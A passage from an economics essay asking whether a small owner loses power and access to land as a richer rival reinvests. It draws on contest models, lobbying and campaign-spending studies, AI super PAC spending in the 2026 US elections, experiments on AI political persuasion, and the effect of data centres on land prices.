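B holds back because it receives most of the output, so it bears most of the cost when its own resources go into fighting. Anything A produced would mostly go to B, so A loses little by producing nothing. The advantage shrinks as the contest becomes more decisive:

| Decisiveness | A's part if both spend everything on fighting | A's part if each side also chooses how much to produce |
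|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.000003% | 1% |

At a decisiveness of 4, A gets less than its share of resources. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when decisiveness is high enough. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects and found support for it.

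Taken literally, the model implies that a small owner such as A should prefer anarchy to the rule of law, because secure property would leave A with only its 1.3%. But several of the model's assumptions are doubtful in A's situation.

The model assumes that all output can be seized, and in it two equal sides spend half of everything on fighting. Skaperdas and Vaidya, by contrast, put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3% of world output. That figure leaves out crime, policing and lawsuits, but it still suggests that most production today is fairly secure.

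In the model, an 11% chance of winning all the output is also worth the same as a certain 11% of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. If the winner takes all, A has an 89% chance of ending up with nothing. An owner already 117 times richer than it was would be foolish to take that bet if it could keep its fortune without fighting.

The model also assumes that each unit spent on fighting is equally effective for both sides. If B's larger budget buys better weapons, so that each of its units counts for ten of A's, A's part falls to 3.6%. If each counts for a hundred, it falls to 1.1%. Higher productivity doesn't help B in the same way. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when both sides produce, the less productive one fights more and gets the larger part. If A and B had equal resources but B were four times as productive, A would spend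 twice as much on fighting and take two thirds of the output. With only 1.3% of the resources, A produces nothing, so B's productivity doesn't change how they divide the output.

Finally, the model has only one round. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that a side that cares a great deal about the future may prefer open war to a settlement, because victory now weakens its opponent permanently. B is such a side, since it has reinvested everything for fifty years.

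### What the data can settle

Researchers have produced a great deal of theory about contest functions but few measurements. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers rarely observe effort, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers, casualties or money, which miss morale and intelligence. Effort also responds to the result, as when a basketball coach rests the best players because the team is far ahead. In a study of the American professional basketball league, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and all games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for.

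Even with good data, it is usually hard to tell which formula fits best. Jia and colleagues describe a 1965 comparison that favoured a model with normally distributed luck over the logistic one for several data sets, and a 1966 comparison that favoured the logistic model for all six of the data sets it used. Hwang built a function that has the ratio and difference forms as limiting cases, and estimated it on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. The ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles better. There is still no consensus on which form is right in general. Economists also commonly assume, without evidence, that *m* is at most 1, usually because this guarantees that their models have a simple solution.

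Contests between fairly equal sides provide little evidence about what happens to an owner as small as A, because the ratio and difference forms predict similar odds in those contests but very different odds when one side is much smaller. With *m* = 1 in the ratio form and *k* = 0.01 in the difference form, both give A a 45% chance if A spends 90 and B spends 110. At 50 against 150, they give 25% and 27%. At 10 against 775, the ratio between the owners in year 50, they give 1.3% and 0.05%.

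Very unequal contests are not much more informative. Jia and colleagues point out that estimation works only if, for every way of splitting the contestants into two groups, each group sometimes beats the other. If one group always wins, the estimate of its advantage grows without limit.

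## Does political influence depend on absolute or relative resources?

Politics is one of the few contests in which researchers have measured both what each side spends and what it gets. One way to sort their findings is to ask what would happen if every group in a country multiplied its political spending by ten. If only relative spending counts, the same groups would win and the extra money would be wasted. If groups need to pass a threshold, such as being able to afford a lobbyist, some that were too poor to be heard would now be heard. If influence saturates, small spenders would catch up with large ones. A's wealth grows 117-fold while its share falls to 1.3%, so A would do well if influence has a threshold or saturates, but badly if only relative spending counts.

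### Groups that pull against each other

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), the economist Gary Becker modeled politics as a struggle over taxes and subsidies. Each group spends money and effort on political pressure, and an influence function turns all the groups' pressure into policy. Influence sums to zero, because a subsidy for one group has to come from a tax on another.

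Bullock (2008), in *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, works through an example with farmers and taxpayers. Before anyone lobbies, the farmers' welfare is 400 and the taxpayers' is 700. When both sides lobby, the farmers spend about 50 and the taxpayers about 41, and the government pays farmers a subsidy of 61 cents on each unit they grow. The subsidy costs the taxpayers 42 but brings the farmers only 35. The other 7 is wasted because the subsidy draws resources into farming that would be worth more elsewhere. After paying for their lobbying, the farmers have 384, less than the 400 they started with. But if only the farmers stopped lobbying, the taxpayers' pressure would turn the subsidy into a tax.

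The absolute amount of spending can matter even when influence is zero-sum. If both sides in this example doubled their spending, the taxpayers' loss would rise from 42 to 57 under Bullock's formula. Becker's theory is compatible with many formulas, including some in which doubling both sides' spending would leave the loss unchanged.

Total wealth has no direct role in the theory. Each group spends on pressure until another dollar brings in only a dollar, so farmers don't lobby harder for a subsidy just because they have become rich. A group's influence depends on how much it has at stake and how efficiently it produces pressure compared with its rivals, for instance by stopping members from leaving the work to others. A group that gets better at lobbying can therefore still lose influence if its rival improves faster.

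Taxes and subsidies waste resources, which gives A some protection. Becker found that when they waste more, the groups receiving subsidies press less for them and taxpayers resist more. The amount wasted depends on what people own. In Bullock's example, a subsidy worth 60 to farmers wastes 20 if output responds moderately to price, and 38 if it responds more strongly. The supply of land hardly responds at all, because nobody can make less of it to avoid a tax. So the seafront that holds its value well for A is also land that B could tax with little waste.

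*The Invisible Hand of Politics* (McMurray 2025) models policy as a point on a line that citizens pull towards the positions they want, as in a tug of war. The further policy is from a citizen's ideal, the harder that citizen pulls. If everyone becomes better at pulling by the same factor, everyone makes more effort and policy settles where it did before. If pulling becomes easier for only some citizens, policy settles closer to what they want.

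Suppose A wants policy at 0, B wants it at 100, and doubling an owner's wealth makes any given effort half as burdensome. Policy then settles at the average of the two ideals, weighted by wealth. It is at 50 in year 0, 70.5 in year 10 and 98.7 in year 50, even though A exerts much more effort in year 50 than in year 0. Making both owners ten times richer would not change the policy.

The assumption about cost is too harsh for politics today, because much political effort takes a citizen's own time, and rich people have no more hours in the day than anyone else. The assumption would become more realistic if AI agents did the lobbying, writing and organising.

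### Groups that bid for policy

Becker's government has no aims of its own and only responds to pressure. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, instead describe politicians who value both campaign contributions and voters' welfare. Industries offer contributions in return for tariffs, and each industry's offer is its best reply to the others'. Let *a* be the value the government puts on a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. The government then chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of welfare, with a weight of 1 + *a* on organised groups and *a* on everyone else.

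Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated *a* at between 50 and 88 from the pattern of US trade protection in 1983. If *a* is 50, the two weights are 51 and 50. A tariff worth 100 to an organised industry would pass if it cost everyone else 101, but not if it cost them 103. Being organised gave an industry only a slight advantage.

This is reassuring if only B lobbies, but not if both A and B do. The government then gives their benefits equal weight, so it sides with whoever has more at stake, measured in money. That will usually be B, whatever *a* is, as in other contests over things that owners want for their own sake. Even a government that ignored contributions would side with B, because the model measures welfare in money.

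Real politicians also need votes. In *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman 1994), parties choose platforms to attract both voters and contributions. Some voters judge the platforms, while others respond to advertising. Grossman and Helpman assume that the second group's votes depend on how many more dollars one party spends than the other. If both parties spent ten times as much, the gap would be ten times wider and the better-funded party would win more of these voters, though it would still have to consider the voters who judge platforms.

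### How much does it cost to be heard?

If governments sold policy for anything near its value, we would expect groups to spend far more than they do. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 federal elections, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. A political action committee (PAC), the legal channel for donations from companies and unions, could give a candidate up to $10,000. The average PAC donation was about $1,700, and only about 4% of donations were at or near the limit.

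They also reviewed around forty studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote. In about three quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that most political giving is a form of participation, which people buy more of as their incomes rise, rather than an investment in policy. The small sums also help explain Goldberg and Maggi's estimate, since a government that put a high value on contributions would have given lobbies much more protection.

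Donating money does seem to help people get meetings with politicians. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The request described them, at random, either as local donors or only as local constituents. Offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 2.4% of cases when the request described them as constituents, and in 12.5% when it described them as donors.

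The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy. But if donating brings access, A is better placed to get it in year 50 than in year 0, because A is 117 times richer by then and could easily afford to donate.

The danger is that the threshold will rise. A senator's working week doesn't get longer when donors get richer. If enough people pass the threshold, the senator has to choose among them, and those who give most may go first. Staff with AI tools could read and answer every letter, but the senator would still see one visitor at a time. Even in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, seven offices in eight turned the donors down or offered a meeting with somebody more junior.

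### Where more spending adds little

Candidates who spend more usually win, but this is weak evidence that the spending helped, because donors like to back winners. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994) partly avoids this problem by comparing races between 1972 and 1990 in which the same two candidates met more than once. Their personal qualities were much the same each time, while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, raised a candidate's vote share by about a third of a percentage point.

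Experiments support this. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising, and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of such campaigning on which candidate people choose in a US general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds months in advance, but the effect had faded by election day. It did find effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

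These experiments measure what one more leaflet or visit achieves when both sides are already campaigning, not what would happen if one side stopped. A candidate with no money might remain unknown and lose badly. So the evidence suggests that extra spending achieves little above some minimum, and it comes from a country where both main parties usually spend well above that minimum.

Lobbying shows a similar pattern. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington and followed each for up to four years. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that the two sides were often fairly evenly matched, since other large companies tend to oppose a large company or trade association.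 Another is that the system strongly favours the status quo.

That second reason complicates the result, because if rich groups got the policies they wanted long ago, a study of attempts to change policy will miss most of their influence. The bias toward existing policy can also help A. Someone who only wants to keep an existing legal protection can often hold off a much richer opponent, much as a draw protects an owner who wants a veto. The bias doesn't help A on questions the law has not settled.

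### Where a rival's lead still counts

Spending appears to matter more outside the United States. Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2022), in *The heterogeneous price of a vote*, studied French legislative and British general elections from 1993 to 2017. France banned corporate donations in 1995, which shifted spending for reasons unrelated to candidates' popularity, because some candidates had depended on those donations more than others. Spending more per voter raised a candidate's share of the vote in both countries. Radical and extreme parties gained much less from it than mainstream ones, partly because some people are embarrassed to vote for them.

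Both countries limit what candidates may spend, so their campaigns are much cheaper than American ones. At that lower level of spending, an extra euro may still have an effect.

Brazil directly changed the gap between candidates by introducing spending caps before the 2016 mayoral elections. Each town's cap depended on the highest amount anyone had spent there in 2012. If this was below about 143,000 reais, the cap was 100,000. Above that, the cap was 70% of the 2012 figure. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, used the abrupt change in the rule at 143,000 to separate the effect of the caps from other differences between towns. Tighter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and put less of their own money into their campaigns. Incumbents were less likely to be re-elected. The researchers found no significant short-run improvement in schools or health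 care.

A cap is the opposite of the tenfold test because it cuts the biggest budgets and leaves small ones unchanged. The results suggest that a rich rival's spending had been keeping poorer people from standing, an effect that studies of candidates who do stand would miss. A falling share may therefore hurt A before the campaign starts, when A decides whether to enter a contest with B.

### Do the affluent get their way?

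*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Gilens and Page, is probably the best-known evidence that the rich control US policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the positions of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and the most powerful interest groups. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

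The views of people in the middle had almost no independent effect on policy once the affluent and interest groups were taken into account. A proposed change was adopted 18% of the time when about one in five affluent people supported it, and 45% of the time when four in five did.

Critics doubted that this amounts to rule by the rich. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on about nine tenths of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the statistical method tends to greatly underestimate the middle's influence because the two groups' views are so closely correlated.

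The study is also weaker evidence about A than it seems. Somebody at the 90th percentile earned roughly $146,000 a year in 2012 prices, a comfortable income but negligible beside a billionaire's. Such a person resembles A more than B. If the affluent do have influence, they have it even though the very rich vastly outspend them, which would suggest that influence depends on reaching a threshold of resources. But Gilens and Page had no separate measure of what billionaires wanted, so the affluent may seem influential only because they agreed with billionaires.

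### The AI industry's money in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 US elections, rival parts of the AI industry spent heavily on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They mainly used super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the two main AI super PAC networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

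Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written a law regulating AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. A week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. He lost even though his side spent almost twice as much as its opponents, so relative spending did not decide this race. Leading the Future did not gain much either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

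The networks then became cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, as public anger over data centres and jobs grew. Almost everyone who had spent money got poor results in November. The table combines Stan's figures for New York and South Carolina with those from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

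| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores, $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
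| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Cryptocurrency firms had spent even more. Their main committee, Fairshake, advertised a misleading success rate of roughly 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losers. Small donations to near-certain winners improve a committee's win rate and may earn some gratitude, but they don't change who sits in Congress.

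The crypto industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. Total spending on the race was above $500 million, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026), so even this large sum was at most about an eighth of the total.

Heavy spending can also backfire. Elon Musk spent more than $200 million to help the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, made an ad in which he stood before a wall of televisions playing the attack ads Musk had paid for. Talarico won by 10 points. The ordinary contest functions can't represent this, because in all of them spending more never hurts the side that spends it.

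One election can't show how much money matters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, notes that Democrats won control of Congress, partly because voters disliked AI data centres. Many of the candidates backed by AI money were Republicans who might have lost by more without it. Committees also often spend most where they expect a close result, so the spending was not randomly assigned.

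Money can also influence politicians without changing any votes. White thinks much of the crypto committees' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that these defeats have reduced that fear. The strength of such a threat depends mostly on how much money the committee has compared with what one candidate can raise. But a threatened candidate may find a rich donor on the other side, as Bores did. A's position is therefore much safer if there are several owners like B who disagree with one another than if there is only one.

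### Votes do not grow with wealth

The donors spent all this money to influence votes they could not own. B has 77.5 times A's wealth in year 50, but if A and B are two people in the same democracy, each has one vote. If A is instead a large group of people who together hold 1.3% of all wealth, it may have most of the votes.

Votes are the largest counterweight to a falling share, because they don't depend on either absolute or relative wealth. In a contest function, votes resemble a head start, which matters less as spending grows, but only if the extra spending keeps adding to a side's impact. If persuasion saturates, as it seems to in American general elections, the votes of people who have already made up their minds keep their full weight however much anyone spends. Voters could also use the government to slow the fall in share, for example by taxing large fortunes.

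Votes give people limited control over policy because they choose representatives, and most of the details of policy get little public attention, which leaves more room for lobbyists. Votes also count only inside a country's borders, so A has no electoral power over B if B lives in another country. The evidence of saturation comes from campaigns that spent a tiny fraction of the wealth available. No one has yet observed an election in which the largest owners spent a substantial part of their fortunes or had much better tools than advertisements and canvassers.

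### Could AI persuasion change the balance?

If AI can persuade voters much better than a television advertisement, the point of saturation will move, which would help whoever can pay for the best systems. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in an upcoming election. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the estimated effect of a typical campaign video. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters about 10 points.

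*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes such systems effective, through experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinions. Training models specifically to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructing them to use a better strategy increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

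With these returns, if owner B can afford 77.5 times as much training computation as owner A, B's model gains about three points more. Multiplying both budgets by ten would leave that lead unchanged. Persuasion therefore depends on relative resources. The dependence is weak, because it takes a huge ratio to produce a modest lead, but even a modest lead can decide a close election.

How a model is trained may matter more than its size. With the special training, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A could therefore make up most of its disadvantage if good training methods spread. An owner that kept a new method secret would have an advantage that these figures don't include. The models in these experiments are also now well behind the best available.

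Such experiments don't measure how hard it is to get people to listen, because participants agree to have the conversation and are usually paid for it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included the cost of reaching voters. It estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but that ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

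If arguments become almost free, voters' attention will be the scarce resource, because its supply is fixed. B could outbid A for it, as it could for a seafront plot. Whether this hurts A depends on how much attention A needs to make its case. If voters want to hear each side once, A needs only enough money to be heard. If they gradually come to favour whichever side they hear most often, A needs a large share of their time. The experiments don't settle this, because only one side argued in each conversation.

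Faithful AI might also help the people whom campaigns try to persuade. If every voter has an assistant that serves that voter, it can check claims, point out what an advertisement omits and refuse calls from campaign bots. B would then have to persuade voters whose assistants can answer its arguments. This protection depends on voters wanting to use it, and many might ask their assistants for material that confirms what they already believe.

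### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes could lose their influence even if nobody manipulated the voters. They compare a state funded by taxes from AI with today's rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources. Such states depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Citizens take less part in politics, and the government has less reason to give them a say.

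An election result also depends on people to carry it out. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that antagonises the population its soldiers come from risks losing their loyalty. Automated forces would remove this check. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to predict and prevent. Elections could go on as before while officials relied on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that few citizens could understand.

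The comparison with oil states does not show that an established democracy would develop the same way. A government that can fund itself without its citizens might still obey the constitution, and its leaders would still lose office if they lost an election and everyone enforced the result. Governments' dependence on taxpayers and soldiers may have been more important for citizens gaining the right to vote than it is for keeping it.

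But the argument does show that the value of a small owner's vote depends on whom the state's machines obey. If they obey whoever holds office, winning one election could bring control that is much harder to reverse, and B would have reason to spend far more on it than anyone has spent on an election so far. If they instead obey the constitution, and refuse orders from a government that ignores an election, A's vote could still matter after the state no longer needs A's taxes.

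## Can richer rivals price an owner out of land?

An owner with little political influence might still live well if it could buy what it needed. Most of what A needs becomes easier to afford as the economy grows, because B's machines can make more of it. The exceptions are land and the energy and raw materials that come from it. If A's relative decline turns into absolute disempowerment, with A unable to meet even its basic needs, being priced out of land is a likely cause.

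### How rent works

Suppose an island has 100 identical plots, and several hundred farmers who could each earn 10 a year from one. They bid against each other until the rent is close to 10. Then several hundred factory owners arrive, each able to earn 1,000 a year from a plot, and their bidding drives the rent towards 1,000. The soil and the farmers are as productive as before, but the farmers can no longer afford the rent. If phones became 100 times more expensive, manufacturers would make more of them until the price fell back to the cost of production, but nobody can add land to the island to bring the rent down.

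If investors can earn a return *r* elsewhere and expect a plot's rent *R* to grow at a lower rate *g*, they will pay about *R* / (*r* − *g*) for the plot. At a return of 20%, a plot with a constant rent sells for five years' rent, and one whose rent grows by 15% a year sells for twenty years' current rent. Buying early therefore protects a tenant only against rent increases that sellers have not foreseen.

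The factory owners can outbid the farmers without being richer, because they earn more from the land. A poor owner with good credit could buy a plot and rent it to a factory. But people don't earn money from the land under their own homes, so their bids for it depend on what they can afford.

### Growth with a fixed factor

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI systems take the place of the factory owners and people take the place of the farmers. If AI systems also use land and energy more efficiently, economic pressure would move these resources away from human uses. In the standard example, the machines bid on B's behalf, but a landlord comparing offers would treat those bids the same as bids the machines made for themselves.

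The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz model this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). Output is *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is the labour of machines. Adding *H* to *M* means that a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. An extra machine makes labour less scarce and capital more scarce, so at the margin existing labour loses exactly what the owners of capital gain.

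Wages in the long run depend on whether people can produce more of the other factor. If that factor is capital, investors build more until each worker, human or machine, has as much as before, and wages recover. Wages stay down if the other factor is land, and landowners receive the gains.

To see the difference, suppose output is the square root of the product of land and labour, and each unit of land or labour earns what the last unit adds to output. An economy starts with 100 plots and 100 workers, then adds 9,900 machines to its workforce.

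| | Before the machines | After, if plots multiply too | After, if plots stay at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Rent per plot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

When the amount of land is fixed, output rises tenfold, but renting a plot that one worker's wage used to cover now takes the wages of a hundred workers.

A lives on returns instead of wages, so only the rise in rent hurts it. Korinek and Stiglitz add that the same thing can happen through housing, even if production never runs short of land, as rich people take the best locations and everyone else moves to the outskirts.

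They also consider a more distant future in which people do not own the most capable machines and compete with them for resources, as in Thomas Malthus's population theory. Machines turn energy and silicon into more machines at a falling cost, while a child needs about as much food and space as ever. They do not expect starvation to be the main result. People might instead have fewer children because they cannot afford enough space and education for them, and the population would shrink.

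### Holder, renter and taxed holder

Rising rents can ruin or enrich A, depending on who owns the land A lives on. Suppose land and other natural resources are separate from the 50 units of wealth that each owner starts with. The rents on these resources always total a twentieth of what the owners' other wealth earns, and whoever collects the rents spends them, so the rest of the standard example is unchanged. Let A be a large group of people who need a quarter of these resources for homes, food and energy.

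| Years elapsed | A's yearly spending | Rent on the land A needs | Rent as a percentage of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 10 | 13 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 25 | 54 | 13 | 25% |
| 50 | 587 | 1,152 | 196% |

If A rents, its whole budget goes on rent by about year 42. In year 50 it can rent only half the land it needs, although it spends 117 times as much as at the start. It could barely cover the full rent if it stopped saving and spent all of the 1,174 units its wealth earns a year. But its wealth would then stop growing, while rents kept rising by nearly 20% a year.

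A tenant can therefore keep paying for land until its share of wealth falls below a threshold. In this example, the threshold is twice the ratio of rents to other earnings, multiplied by the fraction of all land A needs, which is 2 × 5% × 25%, or 2.5%. If A needed only 1% of the land, the threshold would be 0.1%, and A's share would not fall that low until about year 79. A single rich family needs far less than 1% of the land, so it could lose almost all of its share and still afford somewhere to live. The danger is greatest for a large population with a small share of wealth.

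Now suppose A owns its quarter of the land outright and pays no rent. The rental value of its land has grown about 4,600-fold, while its other wealth has grown only 117-fold. A's total wealth therefore grows faster than its non-land wealth, even as its share of all non-land wealth falls to 1.3%. As long as rents keep pace with other income, A's land also brings it about 1.2% of all income, however long B keeps reinvesting.

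A keeps this protection only if it doesn't sell. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted to sell, because people may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems may earn more from the land and so offer more for it. A spends half its returns, so it might sell and spend the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that limits on people's right to sell such holdings to AI systems may be necessary, which would create a kind of human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI. People would need permanent rights to a flow of energy rather than a stock of fuel, which runs out as they burn it. Another option is an income that the state regularly raises in line with the prices of land and energy.

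Taxes can put even an outright owner in the tenant's position. Land taxes cause little economic waste, and *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek 2021) uses rising land prices as its example of a windfall to tax. But such a tax can be dangerous for A, which lives on its land and collects no cash from it. In year 50, a tax of just over half the land's rental value would equal A's entire spending, and A would have to let or sell part of the land to pay it.

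The tax's effect on A depends on how the state uses the revenue. Suppose A's people are half the population and the state divides the revenue equally among all citizens. A 50% tax on all rents would then bring A 1,152 units in year 50, exactly the rent on the land it needs. The two sums also match in every other year because they rise together, so A could afford that land even if it owned none.

Trammell and Patel doubt that land taxes can do much to reduce inequality, since nobody will want to own land if the tax on it exceeds the rent. If rents are 5% of income, the tax can raise at most 5% of income. That would hardly slow B's rise, but in this example 2.5% is enough to keep A housed and fed. A would lose this protection, though, if B gained control of the government and kept the revenue.

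### How much income goes to land?

Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income, much less than in the distant past. They think the share may stay low for a long time and approach 100% only near the limits of technology, when solar panels and robot factories cover the world. They cite Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024), which finds that the share has been below 5%, with no trend, for half a century. In 2019 it was about 3%. The paper's measure covers fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. It excludes urban land, which Trammell and Patel acknowledge would make the share much higher.

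Rent can rise steeply even if resources earn a constant share of the total. If that share is 5%, the total grows 4,600-fold, and nobody can add land, the rent on each acre also grows 4,600-fold. The example above assumed this, and A still ran out of money. A low share means the tenant starts far from the threshold, but the tenant can still approach it.

The resource share might also rise, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital and labour can replace natural resources. If the elasticity is one, the share stays constant, but if it is below one, the share rises as capital and labour outgrow resources. Since 1970 capital and labour have grown faster than resource use while the share has stayed flat, so Eden and Kuruc infer a value of about one. They calculate that if resources halved relative to other inputs, the elasticity would have to be as low as 0.21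 for the share to reach 30%.

But Eden and Kuruc study populations close to today's and warn against extending their results far beyond historical experience. In the standard example, other wealth grows 4,600-fold while land does not grow. In their formula, an elasticity of 0.76 would then be enough to raise the share from 3% to 30% by year 50, and the rent on the land A needs would be about 17 times A's spending. It is hard to tell an elasticity of 0.76 from one of 1 with fifty years of data, so the historical record is weak evidence about an economy growing this fast.

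Technology could prevent this by using land more efficiently. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if land became the main bottleneck, innovators would concentrate on getting more from each acre, and growth would eventually slow to the pace of those improvements. B's fortune could then no longer grow by 20% a year, so slow growth would protect A more than abundance would.

### What house prices show

Most people encounter the land market through housing. Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices barely rose until the middle of the twentieth century, then climbed steeply. Rising land prices account for about 80% of the increase since the Second World War, while construction costs have been flat in recent decades. The 80% figure depends on how much of a home's value is attributed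 to land, but it stays above 70% even if land makes up only a quarter of that value.

Knoll and colleagues connect this with the economist David Ricardo's argument in 1817 that growth favours landlords because the supply of land is fixed. Their data show that this benefit can take a long time to appear. Before the First World War, incomes rose while house prices stayed much the same, probably in part because railways brought cheap land within reach of cities. In the late twentieth century, house prices rose considerably faster than incomes. Countries also differed. Real prices rose by about 2% a year in Australia over the whole period but by only 0.4% in Germany, and in Japan they fell during the last two decades.

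Trammell and Patel do not expect this to make ordinary homeowners rich in an automated economy. Most of a typical home's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which should matter less when nobody commutes. The very rich might compete for the world's most beautiful beach, but they have no use for a million houses around Kansas City. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

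Richer rivals have no reason to outbid anyone for land in Kansas City, which helps tenants there. Owners hoping for a windfall won't get one, but they keep their homes. The argument is weaker where somebody finds a more profitable use for a site.

### Data centres at the auction

Developers of data centres, which house the computers used for AI, have found such a use in parts of the United States. *Servers Over Shelter*, from the National Association of Home Builders, lists deals in Northern Virginia since 2024 at $3.5 million to $6.3 million an acre. Median land prices were about $125,000 an acre in Loudoun County and $94,000 in Prince William County. The medians include land without the power lines and planning permission that developers need, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. The association also has an interest in the matter, because its members are being outbid.

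Home builders are outbid for land for much the same reason as the farmers on the island. Home buyers' budgets limit what a builder can pay for land, and the National Association of Home Builders estimates that 65% of American households already cannot afford a median-priced new home. Data centre operators don't face that limit. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, a developer bought 55 homes and demolished them to build a data centre campus.

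The effect is spreading beyond the suburbs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) reports that a technology company paid about $275,000 an acre for an industrial site in rural Lamar County, Georgia, which assessors had valued at a fraction of that two years earlier. In Loudoun County, 84 acres of farmland sold for $100 million. A broker involved told the property news site GlobeSt (2026) that this was roughly ten times the land's value as farmland, and that he expected such sales to push up the cost of all land.

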